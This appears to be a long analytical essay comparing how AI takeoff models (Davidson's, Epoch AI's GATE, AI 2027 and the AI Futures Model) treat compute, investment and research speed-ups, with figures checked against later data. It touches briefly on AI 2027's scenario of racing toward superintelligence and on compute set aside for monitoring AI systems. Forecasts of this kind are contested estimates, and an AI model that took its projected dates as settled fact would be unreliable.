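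In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an external reviewer raises a different problem, this time with the identity E = S · H · D · F itself. The reviewer argues that multiplying S by compute understates progress, citing the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which in one set of experiments grew with the 0.18 power of training compute. At that rate, going from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP would multiply the advantage by about 150. This is a long extrapolation from one change of design, but if it holds, raising the training-run share also raises the value of every software improvement, and the shortest takeoffs could be even shorter.

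The same reviewer thought that Davidson's estimate of the gap might be too small, which would make takeoff slower. Several of Davidson's lines of evidence are lower bounds. Brain size, for example, is weak evidence about tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines. The right way to combine lower bounds is to take the largest, and averaging them with the others pulls the estimate down.

Investment is a weaker part of the model. No company in it decides whether a larger training run would pay for itself. Once the world wakes up, spending rises at rates that Davidson chose in advance. He calls these assumptions "hacky" and has described the lack of investment decisions as a significant weakness. For instance, AI companies might capture too little of the value they create to raise money for runs costing much more than $5 billion, in which case F could stop rising long before 10%. *GATE*,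 which builds on this model, makes investment a choice.

### What later data changed

World compute has grown much faster than Davidson expected. The 16 million H100e operating at the end of 2025 could perform about 5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year at full speed, 25 times Lohn's figure for discrete graphics processors in 2022. Davidson's assumptions imply roughly a 30-fold increase by 2030, from five times the spending and about six times as many FLOP per dollar. The world had almost reached his 2030 level four years early. This comparison is only approximate, because the two counts cover different chips and Lohn's was very uncertain.

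Spending on the largest runs is also ahead of his forecast. Growing at a constant rate from $10 million in 2022 to $4 billion in 2030, it would reach about $100 million in 2025. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute that year was $9 billion. If its final training run took 9.6% of that, the same share as in 2024, the run cost nearly $900 million.

The same fraction gives a rough value for F. OpenAI had about 12% of the world's compute and used about half of it for research and training, so a final run that took 9.6% of that half would have used about 0.6% of the world total. That is 1.2 OOMs below the 10% cap. The true gap is probably somewhat larger, since Davidson measures F against chips running at full speed and real training runs fall well short of that. Even so, most of the three to four OOMs he saw in 2022 are gone, which leaves much less scope for a takeoff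 driven by one enormous purchase of chips.

F may also take longer to reach the cap than Davidson assumed. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts training compute growth at about fourfold a year, and world AI compute recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If both rates continued, F would rise by about half each year and take six or seven years to go from 0.6% to 10%. At the growth rates he assumed for after wake-up, it would take three or four years.

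Unlike that delay, faster software progress moves Davidson's dates earlier. He estimated that a software doubling time shorter than his two and a half years would bring full automation forward by two to five years. Later estimates put the doubling time at 9 to 16 months, well within the range he would have called aggressive, and Epoch AI's best guess is shorter still. The median dates of 2043 and 2045 therefore look too late even if one accepts the model.

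Faster software progress also shortens the takeoff. If software efficiency doubles every year after the world wakes up, the combined rate in the simple calculation rises from 0.4 to nearly 0.6 OOMs a year once F has reached its cap. If F has one OOM of room, which seems close to what remains now, the takeoff lasts a little over five years instead of eight, before counting any help from AI.

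## World compute in the GATE model

Unlike Davidson's model, *GATE* has a social planner who chooses how much the world invests in AI. The planner weighs the consumption given up now against the consumption that more AI would make possible later. Because the planner spends the world's output and allocates the world's chips, the model tracks world AI compute at every step.

The model runs in a loop. The planner invests part of the world's output in chips and research, which raises effective compute. With more effective compute, the planner can train better AI and run more of it, so AI takes over more tasks. Output then grows, leaving more to invest.

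### From investment to automation

Let Q be the number of FLOP that the world's AI chips can perform in a year. It changes at the rate

dQ/dt = H · I − 0.3 · Q

where H is the FLOP per year that a dollar buys, and I is investment in chips after subtracting the cost of expanding in a hurry. The 0.3 means that 30% of the stock fails each year. Epoch AI based this on the Titan supercomputer, whose chips lasted 2.8 years on average.

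In GATE, adding chips quickly costs much more per chip than adding them slowly. With the default values, spending $200 billion on chips in a year adds about 1.3 times the starting stock, while spending $20 trillion, a hundred times as much, adds only about five times the starting stock. The justification is that the chip supply chain is hard to expand, and a new factory takes about two years to start production. This limits how fast the world's total stock can grow, but a single company can double its own chips by outbidding other buyers, even if nobody builds a factory.

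Effective compute, C, is Q multiplied by software efficiency, S. (Heat from the chips eventually limits Q, but the limit is ten OOMs above the starting stock.) The planner divides C between training AI and running it:

C = C_train + C_run

All of C_train goes into a single training run that continues throughout the simulation. If M is the size of that run,

dM/dt = C_train

Epoch AI argues that this simplification does little harm because training compute grows so quickly that the newest additions make up most of the total, and because a few runs at large laboratories already account for most of it. The first reason is convincing. The second is less so, because those laboratories compete with each other, while the model assumes a single run and a planner with no rivals.

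C_run is the compute that runs the digital workers. One worker needs 10^15 effective FLOP a year for the easiest task. For the hardest, it needs 10^24, or about 30 H100s with 2025 software.

The size of the training run determines which tasks AI can do. AI can also manage harder tasks by running for longer, which at the default settings is worth as much as making the training run about 316 times larger. The fraction of tasks that AI can automate is

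f = 0.1 + 0.9 · log10(316 · M / 10^30.6) / 5.9

This fraction stays at 10% until 316 · M reaches 10^30.6. It then rises by about 15 percentage points per order of magnitude and reaches 100% at 10^36.5. Human and digital workers together produce the world's output, which is limited by the tasks that AI can't yet do.

Software and chips improve according to the growth law, which Epoch AI calibrates so that software efficiency initially grows by 70% a year. This calibration offsets the level of research spending, but nothing offsets an error in the chip stock, because the number of FLOP needed to automate tasks is fixed. The level of compute therefore matters more in this model than in one that uses only growth rates.

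### Starting values

The simulation begins in 2025. These are the defaults in *GATE* that bear most directly on compute.

| Quantity | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| World compute for running AI | 10^28 FLOP a year | 10^27 to 10^29 |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
| Training needed for full automation | 10^36.5 effective FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| World spending on AI chips | $200 billion a year | $50 billion to $800 billion |
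| World spending on software research | $5 billion a year | $1 billion to $25 billion |

GATE's default for world compute, 10^28 FLOP a year, is low. Epoch AI started from two outside estimates, 10^29 and 3 × 10^29 FLOP a year, and divided them by about ten because AI training was unlikely to get all of those chips. That reason is odd, since the parameter measures compute for running AI. About 320,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) running at full speed could supply the default amount. OpenAI alone had about 384,000 H100e at the end of 2024, and all the chips sold worldwide by then amounted to about 20 times the default. The model's planner therefore starts with roughly one company's compute but can spend the whole world's income on more.

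Even this stock is large compared with the largest training run. The planner could put half of it into training for the first year, which would make the run about 100 times larger. After the adjustment for longer running times, that is nearly half of what AI needs to start automating more tasks. *GATE* neither caps the training-run share nor makes it rise gradually, which probably helps explain why its economy takes off so early.

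The published values for research also disagree. The paper's default exponents imply that software eventually grows at 0.44 times the growth rate of research spending, while the documentation lists 1.25 for the same ratio. The paper lowers λ to allow for research becoming more expensive as spending rises, but does not adjust β to match.

### No parameter for a firm

According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the model has more than forty parameters. None of them represents a firm, a market share or the number of competitors. *GATE* explains that using a planner let Epoch AI avoid arbitrary choices about market structure, and leaves the modeling of competing firms to later work.

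GATE's nearest substitute for a single developer's share of compute is an optional "R&D wedge", which makes the planner undervalue research, as a company might if others received most of the benefits. The wedge changes the incentive to do research but doesn't divide chips between owners. A user could also lower the starting compute stock to 10^27 FLOP a year, a tenth of the default, but the planner could still draw on the whole world's output to enlarge it, which no company can do.

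### Headline results and the length of takeoff

In *GATE*, investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when Epoch AI released the model. During automation, the economy grows roughly 6% to 60% a year, which is 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%. Even with modest returns to research, the world builds enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

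According to Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), GATE's default run has $25 trillion of investment in AI in 2025 and economic growth of 23% in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. The economist Seth Benzell, who discusses the model with Fradkin in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), entered the most pessimistic values that the model's website would accept, and the modelled economy still grew by 10% in 2030.

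*GATE* doesn't report a takeoff duration. The nearest equivalent is the time AI takes to go from 20% to 100% of tasks. Davidson uses the same start and end levels, but *GATE* also includes physical tasks. The closest figure it gives is "roughly a decade" for the economic gains to arrive as automation spreads.

Takeoff seems to last about as long in the default run, roughly 8 to 13 years. Potlogea and Ho say growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, so AI can probably do more than 20% of tasks by 2027. Benzell gives the default date for full automation as "2040 or 2035", though this is an offhand reading of the website.

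As a rough check, the equation for f implies that going from 20% to 100% of tasks automated takes 5.3 OOMs of effective training compute. If the world's chips keep growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency by 70%, effective compute grows by about 0.65 OOMs a year, and the transition would take eight years. Epoch AI's low and high values for the compute gap give six and twelve years.

Ten years is a reasonable central value, but it is coarse because the simulation moves in one-year steps and could not measure a takeoff lasting a few months.

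### A more cautious variant

The default run was so aggressive that Potlogea and Ho also tried a variant called GATE B. They set the R&D wedge to 10, had investors believe there was a 50% chance that AI would never be able to do more than 30% of tasks, and assumed that displaced workers never move to other tasks. When AI can do 40% of tasks in this variant, the economy grows by 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak. Around full automation, growth still exceeds 30% a year.

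The wedge and the investors' doubts together lower initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. The wedge alone barely changes it. One likely reason is that λ is only 0.14, so dividing research spending by 10 makes research look 28% less productive. The wedge also does not change the return on buying chips. Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main reason for the remaining gap between the model's investment and actual investment, but they suggested expectations of regulation or heavy taxes, and the unknown cost of automating physical work, as possible reasons.

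### Why the end of the run is unreliable

Epoch AI warns that the model is likely to predict poorly near and after full automation. In the model, training is valuable mainly because it increases the fraction of tasks that AI can do. Once that fraction reaches 100%, the planner stops training. In reality, further training might produce AI that does valuable things no human can do.

The distortion probably starts before full automation, because the planner anticipates full automation, after which more training will be worth nothing. The distortion also means that the model has no equivalent of the time from human-level AI to superintelligence.

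Solving the model adds another source of error. The planner makes five choices a year for 160 years, and an algorithm gradually adjusts all 800 numbers to raise lifetime consumption, but it can settle on a poor plan. When a result looks strange, Epoch AI suggests changing the parameters slightly to see whether it holds. The optional additions can make the simulation especially unstable, so GATE B's more cautious assumptions don't necessarily make it more reliable than the default run.

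### Research compute and rival training runs

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the GATE model for Epoch AI, notes in *Comments from Ryan* that it doesn't separate compute for research experiments from compute for training and running AI. He thought more compute was going to research than to either training or useful inference. OpenAI's figures support this for training but are less clear for inference, which took about half of the company's compute in 2025.

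Money is the only input to research in *GATE*, so a shortage of chips can't delay experiments and AI can't work as a researcher. Automation speeds up research only by making the world richer. *GATE*'s equations split only the production of goods and services into tasks that AI gradually automates, although the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes *GATE* as doing this for AI research.

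This is probably the main reason why takeoff lasts about ten years in *GATE* and only about three in Davidson's results. Without AI automation, Davidson's model also gave a takeoff of about 12 years. Greenblatt objected that *GATE* in effect ignores AI that is faster or better than people. He found even its 95th-percentile scenario much less aggressive than the takeoff he considered most likely.

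Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that *GATE*'s model of research could be much more aggressive. In *GATE*, a software intelligence explosion is possible only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000% a year. They treat this as ruling out such an explosion in the usual sense, in which AI improves rapidly without much change in economic growth. Epoch AI's documentation still divides compute only between training and running AI.

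In another review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub was more sympathetic to the use of a planner. He wrote that if markets were complete enough, competing firms would reach the same result as the planner, apart from the effects of research spilling over to others. But he also pointed out that firms in a winner-take-all market might overinvest early to secure a monopoly. The R&D wedge can't represent this because it only makes research less attractive.

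Benzell was more concerned about duplication. He would divide the training compute by five, because five leading laboratories each train their own model, and guessed that this might delay progress by only a year. Andrey Fradkin, his co-host, replied that companies also use compute for other things, so only part of it might be duplicated. Benzell's guess is about right, because a factor of five is 0.7 OOMs, or 13 months of growth at 0.65 OOMs a year. The delay would make takeoff happen later but hardly change its length.

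## The leading company's share in AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025 with several supplements, follows one company through takeoff, which neither Davidson's simulation nor *GATE* can do. In the scenario, a fictional American developer called OpenBrain automates its coding in March 2027 and has superintelligence by December. One supplement, the compute forecast, estimates how many chips OpenBrain has at each stage. But the takeoff forecast, which produces the headline duration of about one year, assumes that OpenBrain's compute stops growing once takeoff begins.

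### From the world's chips to OpenBrain's

AI 2027's compute forecast, by Romeo Dean, starts from a world stock of about 10 million H100e in March 2025. The stock grows 2.25-fold a year, reaching 100 million by the end of 2027, because each year chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation for their size and manufacturers produce about 1.65 times as much chip area. Dean expects production to be limited by high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins memory to processors. He does not expect silicon wafers to be a constraint before 2028, because AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's relevant production lines in 2023.

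The leading company's share of world compute rises from about 5% at the end of 2024 to about 20% at the end of 2027, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. Because the world total also grows 2.25-fold a year, the company's compute grows about 3.4-fold a year, or 40-fold over the three years. The 5% is an estimate for OpenAI, which Dean thought was renting 460,000 H100e out of a world total of 8.5 million. The 20% is a judgment based on Dean's expectation that leading AI companies would earn tens of billions of dollars a year, which would persuade backers such as Microsoft and Amazon to build aggressively, but no equation connects the revenue to the share.

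Most of the other leading developers gain share too. Anthropic goes from 4% to 11% and xAI from 2% to 12%. Google's advanced AI work goes from 6% to 16%, largely because Google takes chips away from its other businesses. Smaller American users fall from 23% to 11%, and users in the rest of the world fall from 18% to 11%. Dean uses OpenAI only as an example of a leader, and says the projection could describe any of the top one to three companies.

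The table gives the assumptions for each of OpenBrain's models. The last column, the training-run share, is the product of the two columns before it.

| Model | Training period | World compute (million H100e) | OpenBrain's share | Part of OpenBrain's compute used for training | Training-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | Oct 2024 – May 2025 | 10 | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Agent-1 | Jul 2025 – Feb 2026 | 18 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
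| Agent-2 | Apr 2026 – Mar 2027 | 38 | 14% | 36% | 5.0% |
| Agent-3 | Mar – Aug 2027 | 60 | 16% | 24% | 3.8% |
| Agent-4 | Aug – Dec 2027 | 80 | 18% | 20% | 3.6% |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's share of world compute triples, but its training-run share peaks at 5%, half of Davidson's cap. The training-run share then falls during takeoff, whereas Davidson's shortest takeoffs depend on it rising. OpenBrain stops launching large new runs in 2027 and keeps improving the big model it has already trained, which frees chips for research.

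### From a share to a workforce

Dean's split of the company's compute changes just as much as its share of the world's.

| Use of the leading company's compute | 2024 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 20% | 13% |
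| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Average total (million H100e) | 0.25 | 7 | 15 |

The leading company's compute for experiments grows about 500-fold, from 10,000 H100e in 2024 to more than 5 million in late 2027, while its total compute grows 60-fold. The fraction used to run AI researchers stays at 6% because running more of them would leave too little compute for their experiments. Dean calls the world stock of compute and the companies' shares of it an informed forecast, but the split within the company only a best guess. The split also depends on AI advancing as fast as it does in the scenario.

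In early 2027, 6% of OpenBrain's compute is about 400,000 H100e. Dean converts this into a number of AI researchers using memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. A language model has to read its parameters again for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, so bandwidth usually limits it more than arithmetic does. Dean assumes that OpenBrain has the equivalent of 4,000 hypothetical specialised 2027 chips for this purpose, each with the bandwidth of 200 H100s.

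A model with 10 trillion parameters would take up 5 of the chip's 17.8 terabytes of memory. Most of the rest could hold the working memory of 440 copies, each producing 45 tokens a second. The 4,000 chips could therefore run nearly 1.8 million copies at that speed. Running fewer copies makes each one faster, and Dean settles on 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second. By late 2027 OpenBrain has more chips and a smaller model, so it can run 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second.

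The number of AI copies OpenBrain can run is proportional to its share of world compute. The same 6% of the company's compute would run about 100,000 copies if OpenBrain still had 5% of world compute in early 2027 instead of roughly 15%. Even at a 20% share, that 6% would be only 1.2% of world compute, compared with the 10% or 20% that Davidson's simulation can eventually use for AI researchers.

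### One year to superintelligence

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measures progress by capabilities instead of FLOP and sets out four milestones. A superhuman coder matches the best human coder at AI research tasks, but is faster and cheap enough to run in large numbers. A superhuman AI researcher can also choose and interpret experiments as well as the best human. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any human at AI research, and an artificial superintelligence is far better at every cognitive task.

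For each step, AI 2027 divides the time OpenBrain's human researchers would need alone by a speed-up, which is how much faster software research goes with AI than without it.

| Milestone | Median date | Research speed-up | Human-only time to the next milestone | Calendar time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 0.3 years |
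| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | April 2028 | 2,000 | – | – |

The speed-up rises gradually within each step. Nineteen years of human work would take nine months at a constant 25-fold speed-up and four weeks at 250-fold. It takes just under four months when the speed-up rises from 25-fold to 250-fold. The three human-only medians add up to 118 years, and with AI the same work takes about 13 months.

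Kokotajlo and Lifland derive the 19 years by supposing that it takes ten years of human research to automate the median OpenBrain researcher and five more to reach a superhuman one, so cumulative research grows by a factor of 1.5. They define the next step as twice as large, so cumulative research must grow by that factor twice more, from 15 years to almost 34, a difference of 19. If the earlier step took ten years instead of five, the same method would give 60 years.

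In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland called these human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. However, the method avoids the timelines model's mistake about ideas getting harder to find, because the human-only time and the speed-up apply to the same stage of research, when the easy ideas have already been found.

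The 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The assumption of fixed compute probably accounts for much of the upper end. For the last step alone, the interval for how long humans would need without AI reaches a million years, which would take centuries even at a 2,000-fold speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is probably too high, but note that software progress might slow dramatically if training compute never increased. A company stuck at that point could buy more chips, so letting compute grow in the model would shorten the slowest takeoffs far more than the median one.

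### Where compute remains in the takeoff forecast

Compute first appears in the definition of a superhuman coder. The company must be able to use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 AI agents for every human researcher, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. So whether an AI qualifies depends partly on how many chips its developer has.

Kokotajlo and Lifland took the 5% from the compute forecast's row for running AI researchers, and they also used its figure of about 10 million H100e for OpenBrain in 2027. They estimate that 5% of this would run 200,000 copies of the AI, which do the work of 50,000 agents at 30 times human speed, or 30 for each of about 1,700 researchers. With the 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the same AI would provide only about five agents per researcher. It would not meet the requirement until it needed nearly six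 times less compute to run. A smaller share would therefore delay the start of takeoff. It would also delay the later milestones, which have the same requirement, so its effect on the length of takeoff is less clear.

The takeoff forecast uses two numbers from the compute forecast, the 5% and the 10 million, but not in its simulation. It does not use the 20% share or the 3.4-fold annual growth at all. Cutting OpenBrain's share from 20% to 6% and leaving the other inputs alone would still give a takeoff of 13 months. According to AXRP, Dean did much of the compute forecast early, and the team used it directly in the scenario. The takeoff forecast came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning, though it helped them decide how to space the milestones.

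The speed-ups also depend on estimates of how much researchers rely on compute. The fivefold speed-up for a superhuman coder comes mostly from guesses about how much better a company could use a fixed number of chips. If coding were almost instant, the company could temporarily give all its chips to its most valuable team, run smaller experiments, and stop failing ones early. These and similar gains multiply to 5.8, which Kokotajlo and Lifland round down to 5.

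To estimate how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up progress, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked six AI safety researchers how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because frontier research uses more compute, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. A researcher who works 30 times as fast has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work, so progress speeds up about sevenfold (30 × 0.22). They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many researchers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. They then roughly halved the result because copies of one AI share blind spots, which gave a 26-fold speedup.

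This estimate depends on compute per researcher, not the company's total compute. A second estimate, of 24, came from an older survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, who were asked to imagine 30 fast AI copies of each colleague while compute kept growing at its recent rate. Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted the answers to remove the direct contribution of training compute, but they may still reflect growth in experiment compute, which the takeoff forecast excludes.

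The later speed-ups rest on a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The median response implied that replacing typical researchers with the best would make research 3.25 times as productive through better choice of experiments alone. Two such jumps multiply to about tenfold, which raises the speed-up from 25 to 250. The final figure of 2,000 is a further extrapolation.

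Kokotajlo and Lifland also define the speed-up for a company with the staff and chips that OpenBrain would have had on trend, so a change in compute can't affect it. Otherwise, they explain, a sudden influx of chips would raise the speed-up even if the AI stayed the same, because AIs make better use of abundant compute than people do. By the same reasoning, the values of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 are too high for a developer with much less compute than OpenBrain.

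### The growth that the takeoff forecast leaves out

The two forecasts differ on the company's compute in 2027. In the compute forecast, the company's total rises from 7 million H100e in the first quarter to 15 million in the last. The fraction used for experiments rises from 14% to 35%, so experiments get more than five times as much compute. The takeoff forecast holds training and experiment compute fixed over the same months and lists this among its limitations.

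AI 2027 cites an informal Twitter poll that gives a rough idea of how much extra compute speeds up research. Based on 185 responses, the median researcher expected ten times as much compute to make their work 1.2 to 2 times as fast. On that basis, a fivefold increase would make research 1.1 to 1.7 times as fast by late 2027. If the gain built up steadily, the 13-month takeoff would be one to three months shorter. Automated researchers waiting for experiments to finish would probably benefit more than the people polled.

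Most of this effect comes from growth in the world's stock of compute and the shift towards experiments inside the company. The company's share of world compute matters less, since it grows only from roughly 15% to nearly 20% during 2027.

The scenario includes growing compute. In June 2027, AI makes OpenBrain's software research ten times as fast, but AI 2027 estimates that overall progress is only about five times as fast, because half of AI progress normally comes from growth in compute, which has not accelerated. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think at about 50 times human speed, but research is only about 50 times as fast because the company is short of compute for experiments.

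### Forecasts for 2025 and what happened

| Quantity | AI 2027's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100e | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| World growth during 2025 | 2.1-fold | about threefold |
| Leading company's compute, end of 2025 | about 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's share, end of 2025 | 9% | 9% of chips sold, 11–14% of those running |
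| Leading company's compute bill for 2025 | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) |
| Part of its compute serving customers in 2025 | 30% | about half (OpenAI) |

The forecast for the leading company was very accurate. Dean's world total for the end of 2025 was also close, but partly because two errors offset each other. He overestimated the number of chips in 2024 and underestimated how fast it would grow. The compute bill has two values because the supplement gives different spending figures in different sections.

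Dean's estimate of how the company divided its compute fits less well. OpenAI used more of its compute for customers than Dean expected, and probably more for experiments too. Final training runs took under a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024, whereas Dean gave training runs 40% of all the company's compute and experiments 4%. The categories don't match exactly, because Dean's training runs may include runs that never produced a released model. But if experiments already used far more than 4%, compute for experiments cannot grow 500-fold by late 2027.

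AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found compute growth mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. The group's best guess was that no leading company had yet done a run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. The research speed-up was behind schedule, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The leading American companies were within about two months of each other, while the scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead.

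Overall, the measured quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in training compute and staff to slow. After it adjusted for this with its newer AI Futures Model, the forecast was for takeoff to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The adjustment delayed the start by more than half a year but lengthened takeoff by only a few months.

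### A merger that raises the share to 50%

In August 2027, the scenario's White House considers using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the US government direct private industry, to give OpenBrain its rivals' data centres. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. In the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing, this remains a contingency plan, and the company's share in the compute forecast is still no more than about 20%.

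The merger happens in the alternative ending, where OpenBrain slows down. In November 2027 the President shuts down the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain. AI 2027 says this raises OpenBrain's share to 50%. That is consistent with the compute forecast, in which the four main American rivals hold 45% of world compute by the end of 2027, so OpenBrain would need two-thirds of their chips to reach 50%.

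The merger gives OpenBrain 2.5 times as much compute, but superintelligence arrives four months later than in the racing ending. By then, OpenBrain has replaced Agent-4, which made research 70 times as fast, with a safer model that makes it only 20 times as fast. Comparing the dates in the two endings therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the extra compute, and the takeoff forecast doesn't include a version in which OpenBrain has a 50% share.

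Elsewhere, the scenario makes research speed roughly proportional to compute. OpenBrain's Chinese rival, DeepCent, has half as much compute and advances at half the pace, mainly for that reason. In a discussion of arms control, a hidden data centre with 5% of the original compute does research about 5% as fast. The poll behind the takeoff forecast implies that compute has a much weaker effect. Under its rule, a tenth of the compute gives 40% of the speed, and extending that rule to 5% of the compute gives about 30% of the speed.

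The two can be reconciled. The researchers in the poll imagined losing chips but keeping their colleagues. Once AIs do the research, a developer with fewer chips would have fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments, so an input for a single firm's compute would matter more during takeoff than the poll suggests.

### Objections about compute

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* questions whether automated coding could make research five times as fast. Progress also needs chips and data, so making the staff five times as productive would speed it up by much less. To reach a fivefold speed-up, AI would have to automate far more than 80% of the work or choose better experiments than today's experts do. The essay also says that the scenario's final speed-up of about 2,500 times might require a combination of improvements, each remarkable on its own: AI could choose experiments ten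 times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that ruin half of them, and run them on a twenty-fifth of the compute.

Kokotajlo and Lifland mainly answer that skill at choosing experiments has no obvious ceiling near the human level. If AI picks experiments ten times as valuable, the same chips produce ten times as much progress. They guess that the best possible AI could be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at this. Their evidence is the wide gap between typical and top researchers, which makes some superhuman skill plausible but gives little support for a factor of 1,000.

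AI 2027 also responds to the broader objection that compute drives most AI progress. It points out that AI companies pay their best researchers extremely well and that models keep improving at a fixed compute cost, though it acknowledges that some of this improvement comes from training small models on the outputs of larger ones. These points show that talent and software matter, but they do little to answer the part of the objection that says researchers find new algorithms largely by adapting to ever larger amounts of compute. If that is right, progress would slow when compute stopped growing, however good the researchers were.

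Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI have argued that λ/β is probably near or below 1 once one accounts for experiment compute and data, so any software intelligence explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland make central assumptions that imply a ratio of about 4. They defend the higher value by arguing that the usual measurements track how little compute new software needs to match old results, and so miss abilities that the old software could not have reached with any amount of compute.

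AI 2027's own calculation shows how much this disagreement matters. The version in which the second step takes 60 human-only years instead of 19 corresponds to a ratio of about 2.3, close to Davidson's estimate of 2 in 2022. At the same speed-ups, that step would take 11 months instead of just under four. This change would add more time to the takeoff than including the missing growth in experiment compute would probably remove.

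## One project's compute in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the separate forecasts behind AI 2027 with one simulation, the AI Futures Model. It covers the years before AI automates coding and the takeoff that follows. Like AI 2027, it simulates a single leading AI project, but in the new model the project keeps adding chips during takeoff.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

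The model's first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), which could replace the project's whole coding staff. To estimate how much effective compute an AC needs, the AI Futures Project started from a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete reliably, measured in hours of human work. The AI Futures Project guessed what task length would correspond to an AC and extended the trend to that length.

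The group expects the task-length trend to steepen, because an AI that beats people at coding tasks of every length would have no upper limit on task length. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, assuming a steady exponential instead delays the AC by five years, to 2034.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, meaning skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches that of the project's best human researcher. How long this takes depends on the AC's initial taste, how fast it improves, and how much automating coding speeds up research.

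The third stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AI does all the research. Most of the milestones limit how much compute the AI may use.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Compute it may use |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | Replace all the project's coders | 5% of the project's |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Also match its best researcher's taste | 1% of the project's, plus the 5% for coding |
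| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Lead the best researcher by twice that person's lead over the median one | Same as for the SAR |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Half of US AI compute, to do any tenth of the country's remote jobs |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Far surpass the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | No separate limit |

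The AI Futures Model defines its milestones as if the AI were placed in the present day, so a project can't reach one just by buying more chips to run the same AI. The TED-AI milestone is unusual because its limit is a share of a whole country's compute, while everything else in the model concerns one project. The group calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

An automated coder (AC) doesn't have to work as fast as AI 2027's superhuman coder, so takeoff measured from the arrival of the AC starts earlier and lasts longer than takeoff measured from the superhuman coder in the same simulation.

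### A projection for the leading project

The model uses projections of the project's compute and human staff that are made in advance. The compute projection does not respond to what happens in the simulation, so the project doesn't get more chips if AI progress speeds up. The model also assumes how AI companies divide their compute between training, experiments and running AI, whereas the planner in *GATE* chooses the division.

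In most of the simulations, software contributes more than half of the progress towards human-level AI, but compute still has a large effect on the dates. With median settings, the AI Futures Model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the comparable version of the old timelines model. About one year of the difference comes from projecting slower growth in the leading project's compute and staff. Another comes from counting experiment compute, since the old model treated labour as the only input to software research. Most of the other three years come from less help from early AI systems and from ideas getting harder to find.

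The slowdown would come from limits on chip production, investment, energy and recruitment. A single company is also limited because its share of the world's chips can't rise forever. In AI 2027's compute forecast, the leader's share grew about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a company with 12% of world compute would own all of it in a little over five years. So a company's compute must eventually grow no faster than the world's, even if chip production never slows.

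A model by ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapts the AI Futures Project's November 2026 work and likewise uses a fixed projection, with compute growing about 2.8-fold a year. That is close to the recent 2.6-fold growth in world compute and slower than the threefold and fourfold growth in spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. He considers a fixed projection reasonable over about two years, barring a market crash.

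### What growing compute adds to a takeoff model

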